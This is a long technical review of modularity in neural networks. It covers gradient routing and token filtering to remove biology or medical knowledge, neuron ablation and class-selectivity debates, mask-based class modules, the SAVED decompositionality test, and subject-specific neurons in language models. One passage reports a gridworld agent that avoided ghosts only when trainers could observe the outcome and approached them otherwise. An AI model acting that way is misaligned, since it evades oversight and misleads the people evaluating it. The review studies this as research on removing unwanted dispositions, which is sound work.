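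Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models by filtering individual tokens from the training data. This reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, token filtering slowed learning of the medical domain by a factor of 7,000. SGTM's 99% penalty on biology corresponds to a factor of about 100, although that was for a different subject and a small model. Rathi and Radford also report that token filtering can tolerate inaccurate labels if the model trains with enough compute. This weakens the main argument for routing, but only a direct comparison on the same data could show which method works better with inaccurate labels.

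### Loss, post-training and entangled abilities

All these language-model results rely mainly on loss. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge, such as asking them to plan an experiment and comparing the answers. The researchers did check that the higher loss on biology was spread over many words rather than caused by a few extreme errors. That makes shallow suppression less likely, but it doesn't show what a larger model could still do. They also expect that someone could supply the missing information in a prompt.

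After a language model has learned from text, developers normally train it further, for example to make it follow instructions. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this later stage, called post-training, would strengthen or erode the separation between GRAM's modules. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing during post-training, using a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, only the forget adapter learns from that example, and it receives twice the usual gradient to make up for the update that the retain adapter misses. This may help with behaviour that first appears during post-training, but whether a virology module built earlier would survive post-training is a separate question.

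Some abilities may be impossible to separate. Making vaccines and biological weapons requires much of the same biology, and a security researcher needs many of a hacker's skills. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one such ability may unavoidably harm the other, and claim only that routing might achieve a better compromise. They suggest that in these cases it may be easier to isolate a disposition, meaning the part of a network that determines which abilities it uses.

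Cloud and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost on a five-by-five grid. The agent had one expert module for each target, and its trainers could see which target it reached in only some episodes. Ordinary training with rewards taught it to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see the outcome and to approach nearby ghosts when they could not. When they used routing and then switched off the ghost expert, the agent headed for diamonds even when they could not see the outcome. With outcomes visible in 5% of episodes, routing did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

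In this simple world, the remaining expert could guide the agent sensibly on its own. Cloud and colleagues warn that this may not hold in general, because the remaining part may have to control the model in situations that the deleted part used to handle. More training could prepare it for those situations, but could also bring back the disposition that the developer had removed.

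## The view that classes share most of their machinery

Cloud and colleagues needed both routing and a heavy penalty to keep handwritten digits apart. Some researchers would expect this because they think a network becomes accurate by using the same features for many classes. If they are right, ordinary training won't lead a network to build a separate part for each class, and a developer who forces it to will make it less accurate.

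### Why sharing pays

Suppose each feature detector in a network outputs yes or no. Ten detectors can recognise ten classes if every class needs its own, but if classes can share detectors, ten can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns, enough for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Sharing also makes better use of the training data. The fur detector in the toy classifier learns from every picture of a cat or a dog, while two separate fur detectors would each learn from only some of those pictures.

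*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that larger networks have room for separate detectors. In its mathematical model, a network has more features than neurons, and the r-th most important feature has an importance proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. A feature's isolation, s, is high if one neuron carries that feature and little else. The benefit of isolating a feature is log(1 + s) times its importance, and the total isolation can't exceed a limit proportional to the number of neurons, N. Because the logarithm flattens as s grows, the best allocation gives fairly clean neurons to the most important features and leaves the others mixed. The number of clean neurons grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than N.

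To test this, Dravid and colleagues counted the neurons that had a close match in another, independently trained model. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, the count grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones. The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, and one distinguished JavaScript from other programming languages almost perfectly. Larger models therefore have more neurons with a single clear subject, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

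### Responding to a class and mattering to it

The JavaScript result shows what a neuron responds to, but a network may not need that neuron to handle JavaScript. Much of the older debate turns on this difference. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a neuron's response with an index of class selectivity:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

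Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. (Elsewhere in this reference, selectivity refers to the damage from an ablation. Class selectivity refers only to responses.) The neurons of the toy classifier show how far apart the two can be:

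| Neuron | Average activation for cats, dogs, trucks | Class selectivity | Classes lost if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | cats and dogs |
| whiskers | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | cats |
| snout | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | dogs |
| wheels | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | none |

The wheel detector responds only to trucks, but the bias makes it dispensable. The fur detector has the lowest class selectivity, and deleting it does the most damage.

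Real networks show the same mismatch between what neurons respond to and how they affect the output. *Clustering units in neural networks* grouped the neurons of small digit classifiers by each property and found little agreement between the two groupings. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons in an image-reconstruction model that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy image corruption. Restoring those neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

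### Deleting one neuron at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective neurons matter more than others in three networks: a small one for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They set one neuron (or one channel, in the convolutional networks) to zero at a time and measured how much worse the network performed on test images. On MNIST, the rank correlation between class selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, deleting highly selective channels did no more damage than deleting others.

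Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood the deletion of channels better than the five that did worst. They suggested that highly class-selective neurons might harm a network, and that studying them could mislead researchers. They did not test selectivity for features, such as fur, and left open whether the same would be true of neurons selective for those.

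Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides the effect on each one. They deleted single channels from AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Deleting one AlexNet channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points. Deleting another channel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

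For more than half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, deleting that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst-hit of 365 classes will always look badly hit, so Zhou and colleagues also deleted random directions, each a mixture of many channels. Deleting a random direction lowered accuracy on its worst-hit class less than deleting a single channel did. Deleting the ten channels that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while deleting ten random channels had almost no effect.

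Both teams were right about what they measured. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts damage to the worst-hit class quite well. They also found that channels with larger weights tended to matter more, though *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports only a weak relationship. In its CIFAR-10 test, little more than a quarter of the neurons in the top 10% by weight were also important.

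These results rule out a network in which every neuron matters equally to every class, but they do not show a separate module for each class, because the bed channel matters to bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture, with some neurons mattering to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

### Training networks with more or less class selectivity

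Deleting a neuron from a finished network can't show whether the network had to learn class-selective neurons in the first place. It can also understate the importance of a property that several neurons share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training, by minimising

L = L_ce − αS

where L_ce is the same classification loss as in MODA and S is the average class selectivity of the network's channels, leaving out the output layer. A negative α discourages class selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. The table shows what happened when they discouraged it.

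| Network and data | Class selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | about 1 point lower |

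Encouraging class selectivity made ResNet18 worse at every strength they tried, and at the strongest setting accuracy fell to about 25%.

This test would be misleading if class selectivity had only moved from single channels to combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. Discouraging selectivity in single channels also lowered it in the combinations, so it had mostly not moved there. But in the last two convolutional layers, the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before.

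This is the best experimental evidence for the sceptics, since it shows that image classifiers can work well with hardly any class-selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. But the result is about neurons' average responses, and nobody deleted parts of these networks to test whether they could lose one class and still recognise the others. Test accuracy also doesn't capture everything. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the training data. It also describes later work by Leavitt and Morcos, who found that more class selectivity protected networks against adversarial attacks, while less selectivity protected them against natural distortions.

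Encouraging class selectivity did damage in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, whereas MODA separated classes with little loss of accuracy. But Leavitt and Morcos pushed channels in every layer towards a single class, while MODA left the early layers of VGG16 almost entirely shared. Separating classes may reduce accuracy only slightly as long as a network can still share where sharing helps most.

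### Masks as a test of sharing

Csordás and colleagues used weight masks to test sharing more directly. They counted the weights that the masks for two functions had in common, then inverted one mask to see whether the network could still perform the other function.

The first test used networks that could add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. Deleting the addition weights from a feedforward network, which has no loops, reduced its accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Deleting the multiplication weights, of which there were 3.8 times as many, reduced it to 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. In a recurrent network, either deletion reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less. The networks had specialised somewhat, but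 not enough to remove one operation without damaging the other.

The second test examined whether networks share weights when two tasks need the same operation. A network had to compute a + b and c + d, using separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adding mechanism could have handled both, but the networks learned a separate one for each. Deleting the weights for the first sum left the second 94% accurate in a feedforward network and 100% accurate in a recurrent one. The method was able to detect sharing. When Csordás and colleagues copied weights by hand so that the two sums could use the same hidden layers, the masks showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

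In a third test, they trained one network on a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Only the first layer had to change from task to task, yet the network reused few of its old weights until it ran out of unused ones.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the argument from feature reuse. The networks shared machinery between functions when the functions had the same inputs and outputs, or when there was no spare capacity, not because the functions were alike. All the classes of an image classifier have the same input pixels but separate output logits, so on this account we would expect heavy sharing in the early layers and less towards the output.

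Csordás and colleagues used their masks to find the weights exclusive to each CIFAR-10 class. Deleting one class's exclusive weights reduced accuracy on that class by 40% to 60% in a simple convolutional network, and by almost 100% in a 110-layer ResNet. Accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. Removing the weights exclusive to cats or to dogs even improved accuracy on the other animal, presumably because the two classes no longer competed. These results surprised the researchers, who had noted that image classifiers are thought to rely heavily on shared features.

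This is good evidence that classes have some machinery of their own, but the method may exaggerate how much. When a mask was trained without airplane images, for example, "airplane" was always a wrong answer, so training rewarded the mask for suppressing that answer as well as for dropping weights that the other classes didn't need.

Dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, helps explain why different tests disagree. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout in a layer greatly reduced the damage to a class from deleting any one of the layer's channels. But Csordás and colleagues found that classes depended more on their exclusive weights in a network trained with dropout, and in *Clustering units in neural networks*, dropout made neurons fall into much clearer groups. This is probably because a network trained with dropout keeps spare copies of its features, as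 Morcos and colleagues suggest it could. Deleting one copy then does little damage compared with deleting the whole group, so tests on single neurons can make a network look less modular than it is.

### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of modules can accept that classes share features but argue that they do so only in the early layers. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, tested small networks that computed five rules from the same two numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They silenced each weight in turn to see which rules it affected, and scored each layer by how far its important weights served a single rule. With a penalty that pushed weights towards zero, the median score in the last of the three hidden layers was 0.883, while the first layer was much less specialised.

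Without the penalty, however, the scores were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the first, second and third layers, so the deepest layer was no more specialised than the first. MODA also separated the later layers by explicitly training for separation. Both results suggest that developers can confine sharing to the early layers, but they don't suggest that ordinary training does this. Shi and colleagues also mainly tested whether the weights for a rule could work alone, not whether the other rules would still work if those weights were deleted.

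Another reply is that modules may serve groups of related classes, as the bed channel does. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio model. Deleting them affected how well the model recognised genres, while deleting random neurons had no effect. Such groups could help someone inspect or remove a whole family of classes.

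The groups don't always match any category people would choose, though. One AlexNet channel studied by Zhou and colleagues responded to trade signs on a white background, and deleting it made the network worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. In *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (2025), Lan, Xiao and colleagues grouped the neurons of a digit classifier by their connections. Deleting one group lowered accuracy on the digit 3 by about 33% and also significantly lowered it on 1 and 2.

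Both examples fit the idea that networks divide their work by feature, and that classes are combinations of features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports another result that fits. It trained a small network on coloured digits, then looked for the neurons that best predicted the digit and the colour. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three carried the digit and a different one carried the colour, but no neuron belonged to a single class.

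The last reply is that functions that share neurons may still be separate in other units, such as weights or directions. The exclusive weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers support this, as do the directions that Saha and colleagues found in recurrent networks. Leavitt and Morcos's search through combinations of channels limits this reply but doesn't refute it, because their networks kept class-selective combinations in the last layers.

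### What would refute the sceptics

The result with the 110-layer ResNet makes the strongest sceptical view, that classes have no machinery of their own, hard to defend. A more careful version is that most of what a network uses for one class also serves others, and that separating the classes reduces accuracy.

To refute the first claim, researchers would need an accurate, ordinarily trained classifier with hundreds of classes. For most classes, they would have to find a part of the network that can recognise the class on its own and overlaps little with the other classes' parts in any layer. Deleting that part would have to stop the network from recognising the class, while harming the most similar classes no more than deleting a random part of the same size would. The exclusive weights that Csordás and colleagues found don't meet this standard, because they are only what remains after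 excluding every weight the other classes use.

The second claim would be wrong if a network trained to separate classes into modules performed as well as an ordinary one on data as varied as ImageNet, while its modules stayed small and distinct. MODA has not achieved this, since its ResNet18 modules for ImageNet classes each contained almost the whole network.

An easier test would repeat the CIFAR-10 mask experiment with increasing numbers of classes in a network of fixed size. Csordás and colleagues say that their result assumes a network with enough capacity for its data. If networks share weights mainly because capacity is limited, there should be fewer exclusive weights as classes are added. If there were not, the sceptics would lose their main explanation for sharing.

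## Do class modules reproduce the original network's decisions?

Most researchers who recombined class modules compared the modules' accuracy with the original network's. But two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and its recombined modules misclassify 40 of those but correctly classify 40 that the network got wrong. Both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 80 images. Someone who studied the modules to learn about the original network would be misled about those 80.

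This happens often when engineers compress language models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six kinds of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. When they pruned a model with Wanda, accuracy barely moved while the number of switched answers rose steadily. The gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, which makes those answers more likely to change. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of the wrong answers to a set of exam questions and 5.0% of the right ones.

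A classifier's logit margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, measures how close a decision was. It is zero on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. In the toy classifier, the margin is 1.5 for an ordinary cat and 0.5 for the hairless cat. The replica that relied only on whiskers agreed with the original about the ordinary cat and disagreed about the hairless one. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found that less confident decisions also changed more often when a text classifier with 421 million parameters was compressed. Averaged over six ways of compressing it, 23.4% of decisions changed in the least confident fifth of cases and 2.6% in the most confident fifth.

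### Decompositionality

Lee and colleagues therefore judge modules by their decisions near the boundary. Their term for whether a network can be split into faithful and distinct modules is decompositionality. Let ŷ(x) be the original network's answer to an input x, ŷ′(x) the answer of the modules together, S_k the units in module k, and S all the units in the network. The modules must meet three conditions:

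- Boundary disagreement: P(ŷ′(x) ≠ ŷ(x), given that x is within a distance τ of the boundary) ≤ ε
- Overlap: |S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j| ≤ γ for every pair of modules
- Size reduction: |S_k| / |S| ≤ 1 − η for every module

Researchers choose the limits ε, τ, γ and η. The first condition is a form of behavioural fidelity.

The toy classifier's modules for cats, dogs and trucks can meet all three conditions. Each module computes its own logit exactly, the largest overlap is 1/3, and no module has more than half the neurons. But deleting the cat module would also remove the dog class. Decompositionality is therefore relevant to auditing, but it doesn't show that anyone can safely remove a class.

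### How SAVED looks for modules

SAVED, a procedure from Lee and colleagues, starts with one copy of the network for each class. The copy for cats, for example, has two outputs, the cat logit and the largest of the other logits. SAVED then generates inputs close to the decision boundary by altering an input until the network's answer changes, testing the midpoint between the original and altered versions, and keeping whichever half contains the change. Repeating the halving brings the two versions as close to the boundary as desired.

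Next, SAVED learns a mask for each copy, using ordinary data and the boundary inputs. The weights stay frozen, and each mask removes half the neurons or channels. To classify an input, Lee and colleagues run all the masked copies on it and choose the class whose copy gives its own class the highest logit. They then check the three conditions. Because they can't compute the exact distance to the boundary, they measure disagreement on the 20% of the data with the smallest logit margins.

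### One pass and three failures

Lee and colleagues set the limits at 0.1 for disagreement (ε), 0.5 for overlap (γ) and 0.3 for size reduction (η). They tested BERT-small, a language transformer, on two tasks. In DBPedia-14, the model sorts descriptions of things such as companies, athletes and plants into 14 categories, and in AG News it sorts news stories into four.

| Measure | Limit | DBPedia-14 | AG News |
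|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary disagreement | at most 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.213 |
| The same, with an allowance for sampling error | at most 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.247 |
| Largest overlap | at most 0.5 | 0.363 | 0.395 |
| Share of units removed | at least 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result | | pass | fail |

Lee and colleagues also tested two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small. The modules from both were distinct enough but disagreed too much with the original network. DeiT came closer to meeting the disagreement limit than ResNet, but they don't report the figures for either, so it's unclear how far DeiT was from meeting it.

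The DBPedia results also varied widely between classes. When modules were judged separately, the best disagreed with the original on 1.7% of boundary inputs and the median on 6.8%, but the worst disagreed on 50.7%, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no question about one class. Lee and colleagues suggest that the worst module's class has many close neighbours. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) reports a related problem in compressed models, where accuracy can fall slightly on average but much more for some groups.

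The combined modules can still classify an input correctly when one module fails on its own, because the final answer comes from comparing the logits that the modules give their own classes. Suppose the module for the correct class gives that class a logit of 3 and another class a logit of 4. On its own, this module rejects the correct class. But if every other module gives its own class a logit below 3, the combined answer is correct. An auditor who examined only the first module would wrongly conclude that the original network rejects the input. Anyone auditing a class therefore needs the figure for that class's module as well as the average.

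### Fidelity and overlap

Lee and colleagues compared SAVED with two standard pruning methods on DBPedia-14. One, Wanda, ranks weights by their size and the activity of their inputs. The other ranks units by how much information their activations carry about the labels (mutual information). Each method removed half the network.

| Method | Boundary disagreement | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SAVED, all units starting equal | 0.052 | 0.363 |
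| SAVED, units with large weights favoured at the start | 0.127 | 0.922 |
| Wanda, removing individual weights | 0.010 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 0.380 | 0.989 |
| Mutual information, removing whole units | 0.349 | 0.867 |

Wanda matched the original's decisions best when it removed individual weights, but its 14 modules were almost identical to one another. Ranking decompositions only by disagreement with the original would put this one first, even though it barely separates the classes. The definition therefore needs a limit on overlap.

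In the vision models, Lee and colleagues found that masks that preserved decisions near the boundary overlapped heavily, while masks that overlapped less changed too many decisions. They conclude that vision models spread information about each class over many shared features. The DBPedia results don't follow this pattern, because among the methods that removed whole units, the one with the least overlap also had the least disagreement. Wanda's high overlap doesn't show that reducing it would have made its masks less faithful to the original network's decisions, since Wanda selects weights that matter in general and isn't designed to separate classes.

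SAVED's low overlap is also weaker evidence of separation than it looks. If two masks each keep a random half of the units, a given unit has a 1/4 chance of being in both and a 3/4 chance of being in at least one, so the expected overlap is 1/3. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the general formula as (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s is the fraction removed. SAVED's largest overlap on DBPedia-14 is 0.363, only slightly above the 1/3 expected by chance.

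The masks may still have found units that matter to particular classes. But if BERT-small has many spare units, different halves of it might work equally well for the same class, and training might pick one more or less arbitrarily. Lee and colleagues could test this by training two masks for the same class from different random starts. If these overlapped no more than masks for different classes do, the low overlap between classes would reflect spare capacity rather than class-specific parts. Their comparison also lacks a random baseline, which would measure the disagreement when each class gets a random half of the network.

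### Small margins and the true boundary

Lee and colleagues prove a theorem meant to connect the measured disagreement to the definition. It states that, with probability 1 − α, the measured value is within

√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

of the true disagreement near the boundary, where n is the number of inputs. With α = 0.05, this gives the allowance of about 0.012 for DBPedia-14, which corresponds to roughly 14,000 low-margin texts.

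The formula is a standard bound on sampling error, but the proof assumes that inputs with small logit margins are the ones near the decision boundary. Suppose one image has a margin of 3 that shrinks by 10 per unit of pixel change, and another has a margin of 1 that shrinks by 1 per unit. The first image is 0.3 units from the boundary and the second is 1 unit away, so the image with the larger margin is closer. The bound therefore applies to disagreement among low-margin inputs, and collecting more of them would not make it apply to inputs near the true boundary.

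Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins rank inputs in the same order as their distances from the decision boundary. They prove that margins can reliably identify inputs near the boundary only in such networks. In 32 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, the rank correlation between margin and distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was at least 0.68 in all but two. Margins are therefore often a reasonable substitute for distance in classifiers trained this way, but researchers need to check each network. Ngnawé and colleagues add that distance may mean little in networks without this training, because nearly every image lies close to the boundary. For text, researchers must first decide what distance means, since nobody can change a word by an arbitrarily small amount.

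According to a second theorem, if the modules disagree with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs near the boundary, they disagree on at most ε + δ of all inputs, where δ is the probability that an input lies away from the boundary and gets a different answer. But the definition does not require δ to be small, and SAVED's final check excludes the 80% of inputs with larger margins.

Whether that matters depends on how the modules were made. When Khan and Tiwari rounded their model's weights to 8 bits, the margin predicted almost perfectly which decisions would change (AUROC 0.99). When they removed a quarter of the attention heads, 27% of decisions changed and the AUROC fell to 0.72, so more of the changed decisions were ones the model had been fairly sure of. SAVED similarly removes half of the units, so it could change many confident decisions and still pass the test.

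### What the limits decide

The verdicts depend on limits that Lee and colleagues chose. BERT-small would have failed on both tasks if they had allowed at most 5% disagreement, and passed on both if they had allowed 25%. Whether modules are distinct enough also depends heavily on how much the masks remove. A module may keep up to 70% of the units, but two random masks of that size would have an expected overlap of 0.54, which is above the overlap limit.

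Taking the lowest 20% of margins also makes the tasks hard to compare. At a logit margin of 1, the model's answer has about 2.7 times the probability of the runner-up. In Khan and Tiwari's experiments, 4% of texts resembling the training data had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of questions from public benchmarks. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of decisions on the first group and 21.4% on the second. The lowest 20% may therefore be mostly near-ties in one dataset and mostly fairly safe decisions in another. This alone could explain why BERT-small passed on DBPedia-14 and failed on AG News.

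Another explanation, offered by Lee and colleagues, is that each module has to cover a broader range of subjects when there are only four classes. They acknowledge that the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as vocabulary, and that only a controlled study could isolate the cause.

### Do language and vision really differ?

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers "largely preserve" their decision boundaries, while vision models face intrinsic barriers to decomposition. But they tested only one language model, BERT, on two tasks, and it passed only one. Their comparison of architectures lists BERT as a pass and leaves out AG News, the task it did not pass. They also describe the difference as architectural, although DeiT, one of the vision models, is a transformer too. If the difference is real, it may be due more to the difference between images and text than to architecture.

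The vision models might also have failed because SAVED keeps the weights frozen and removes whole units. Saha and colleagues could separate content from style in vision transformers using directions, but not by dividing up the neurons. In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) learned a mask for each CIFAR-10 class and then retrained the weights with the masks in place. Averaged over the classes, their subnetworks were more accurate than a network with a single mask for all of them. This shows that image classes can have separate masks without losing accuracy to a shared one, but not that the original network could be decomposed, because retraining produces a new network.

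*Break It Down* (2023) is closer to a fair comparison because it applied the same masking and ablation method to ResNets, a vision transformer and BERT-small. It found modular subnetworks in both vision and language models. But masks trained on a BERT-small with random weights also appeared selective, so a good comparison also needs a random-weights control.

Researchers could settle the question by training transformers of the same size and design on perhaps ten text tasks and ten image tasks. They would need to match the tasks for accuracy, number of classes and spread of logit margins. To test the effect of the number of classes directly, they could train models on 4, 8 and 14 of the DBPedia categories, and on the same numbers of image categories.

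Researchers should also train several copies of each model, because separately trained copies can give different answers even without pruning. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) counted an image as changed only if the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the original networks' most common answer. *As easy as PIE* (2025) applied the same idea to language models.

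For each model, the researchers would plot disagreement against overlap as the masks removed more units, then compare the curve with those from random masks and from repeated masks for the same class. If vision models still disagreed more at the same overlap after the tasks were matched, the difference would be real. If the curves matched, the difficulty of the tasks or the number of classes would more likely explain it. Lee and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so others could already try to calculate the missing vision figures and add a random baseline.

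## Do large language models keep different abilities in separate parts?

Researchers can search a digit classifier for a module for each of its ten classes, but a language model has no fixed list of abilities to look for. They must choose whether to look for parts that handle biology, Arabic, arithmetic or social reasoning, and their results depend heavily on that choice. The results also depend on the architecture. In a dense transformer, researchers must group the neurons themselves. A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, but each expert does not necessarily have its own subject.

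### Groups of neurons in a dense model

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) searched T5, a dense transformer, for neurons that share a function. They built 576 yes-or-no tests of three kinds: 529 on word meaning (such as which of two senses a word has in a sentence), 39 on factual knowledge, and eight on language tasks (such as judging whether a review is positive). For each test, they scored every neuron by how well its activation alone predicted the answer, and selected the best 1% in each layer. Two tests of the same kind shared many more of these neurons than two tests of different kinds. In a network with random weights, any two tests shared about 1% of them, as expected by chance.

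The team then checked whether neurons with the same function belong to the same group. They used MoEfication, which divides each layer into equal-sized groups of neurons that tend to be active together, without changing the model. A group counted as a "functional expert" if it contained far more of the best neurons for a function than expected by chance. For language tasks, 12.0% of the groups qualified, compared with 0.7% when the neurons were grouped at random. The figures were 21.4% and 6.1% for knowledge, and 33.8% and 25.2% for word meaning, where the grouping made less difference.

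Adding random noise to about 3% of the groups, chosen for their importance to language tasks, lowered T5's average accuracy by nearly 30%, leaving it close to chance. Accuracy also fell on five datasets that Zhang and colleagues had not used to choose the groups, which shows that these groups matter for language tasks in general. But the experiment did not test whether T5 retained its knowledge of word meanings and facts, so it provides little evidence on whether the groups matter only for particular abilities.

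### Removing one subject at a time

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, measured the side effects directly. They used selective pruning, which removes the neurons that respond most to one subject and then tests all the others. Each neuron in the MLPs gets a score:

score = (average absolute activation on the subject) / (average absolute activation on general text + ε)

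Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.2 on general text scores about 3 for code. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, which would select the neurons that respond least to the subject, so this is presumably a misprint.)

In Mistral 7B, a dense language model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers removed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy at predicting the next token of the subject's text had fallen by about 20%. This required removing 3.4% of the neurons on average. The table gives accuracy after removal as a percentage of the original accuracy. The exams are multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.

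| Neurons removed for | Physics text | Chemistry text | Biology text | College chemistry exam | College biology exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 79 | 96 | 98 | 78 | 98 |
| chemistry | 98 | 79 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| biology | 98 | 96 | 78 | 108 | 75 |

The three sciences separate well on ordinary text, but on the exams, removing the physics neurons harmed chemistry as much as removing the chemistry neurons did. The exam scores are noisy, since removing the neurons for GitHub code raised the chemistry score to 115% of the original. However, other results also showed less separation than the text figures suggest. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers cut accuracy to 78% on those papers and to 44% on European Parliament proceedings.

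A loss of 20% also leaves most of an ability in place. Pochinkov and colleagues tried larger losses in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes they grouped into 20 families such as fish and insects. When they raised the target from a 50% loss to an 80% loss, the damage to other families grew considerably. Only some of the neurons a class uses therefore seem easy to remove without harming other classes. They think the damage grew because they didn't change the attention layers, which still carried a strong signal about the family they were trying to remove.

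### The same overlaps in an untrained network

Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in copies of both models with random weights, and counted how many each pair of subjects shared. Pairs that shared many neurons in the trained models tended to share many in these copies too. Training generally led dissimilar subjects to share fewer neurons, but it led the two families of vehicles in CIFAR-100 to share more.

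This control matters because an untrained network has no abilities to keep in separate parts. If two collections of medical papers use the same words, they will activate many of the same neurons in any network, including a random one. A map in which related subjects share neurons is weak evidence that training has organised a model by subject. Only the difference between the trained and untrained maps can show that. Pochinkov and colleagues take the resemblance between the maps as support for the idea that random networks already contain useful structure, but similar wording in the texts would explain it more simply. They also used only one random copy of each model.

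Zhang and colleagues found no such resemblance in their own untrained networks, probably because their test was stricter. A neuron had to distinguish two senses of a word, and responding to a text's general vocabulary doesn't help with that.

### Languages separate better than school subjects

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) compared dividing what a model knows into four groups of school subjects with dividing it into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They tested three dense models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They calculated each neuron's share for one kind of text by dividing its average activation on that text by the sum of its averages on all four kinds. For example, a neuron that averages 6 on Chinese, 2 on Spanish and 1 each on English and code has a Chinese share of 0.6.

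Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.6 for one of the languages or for code. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share that high for a school subject, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time.

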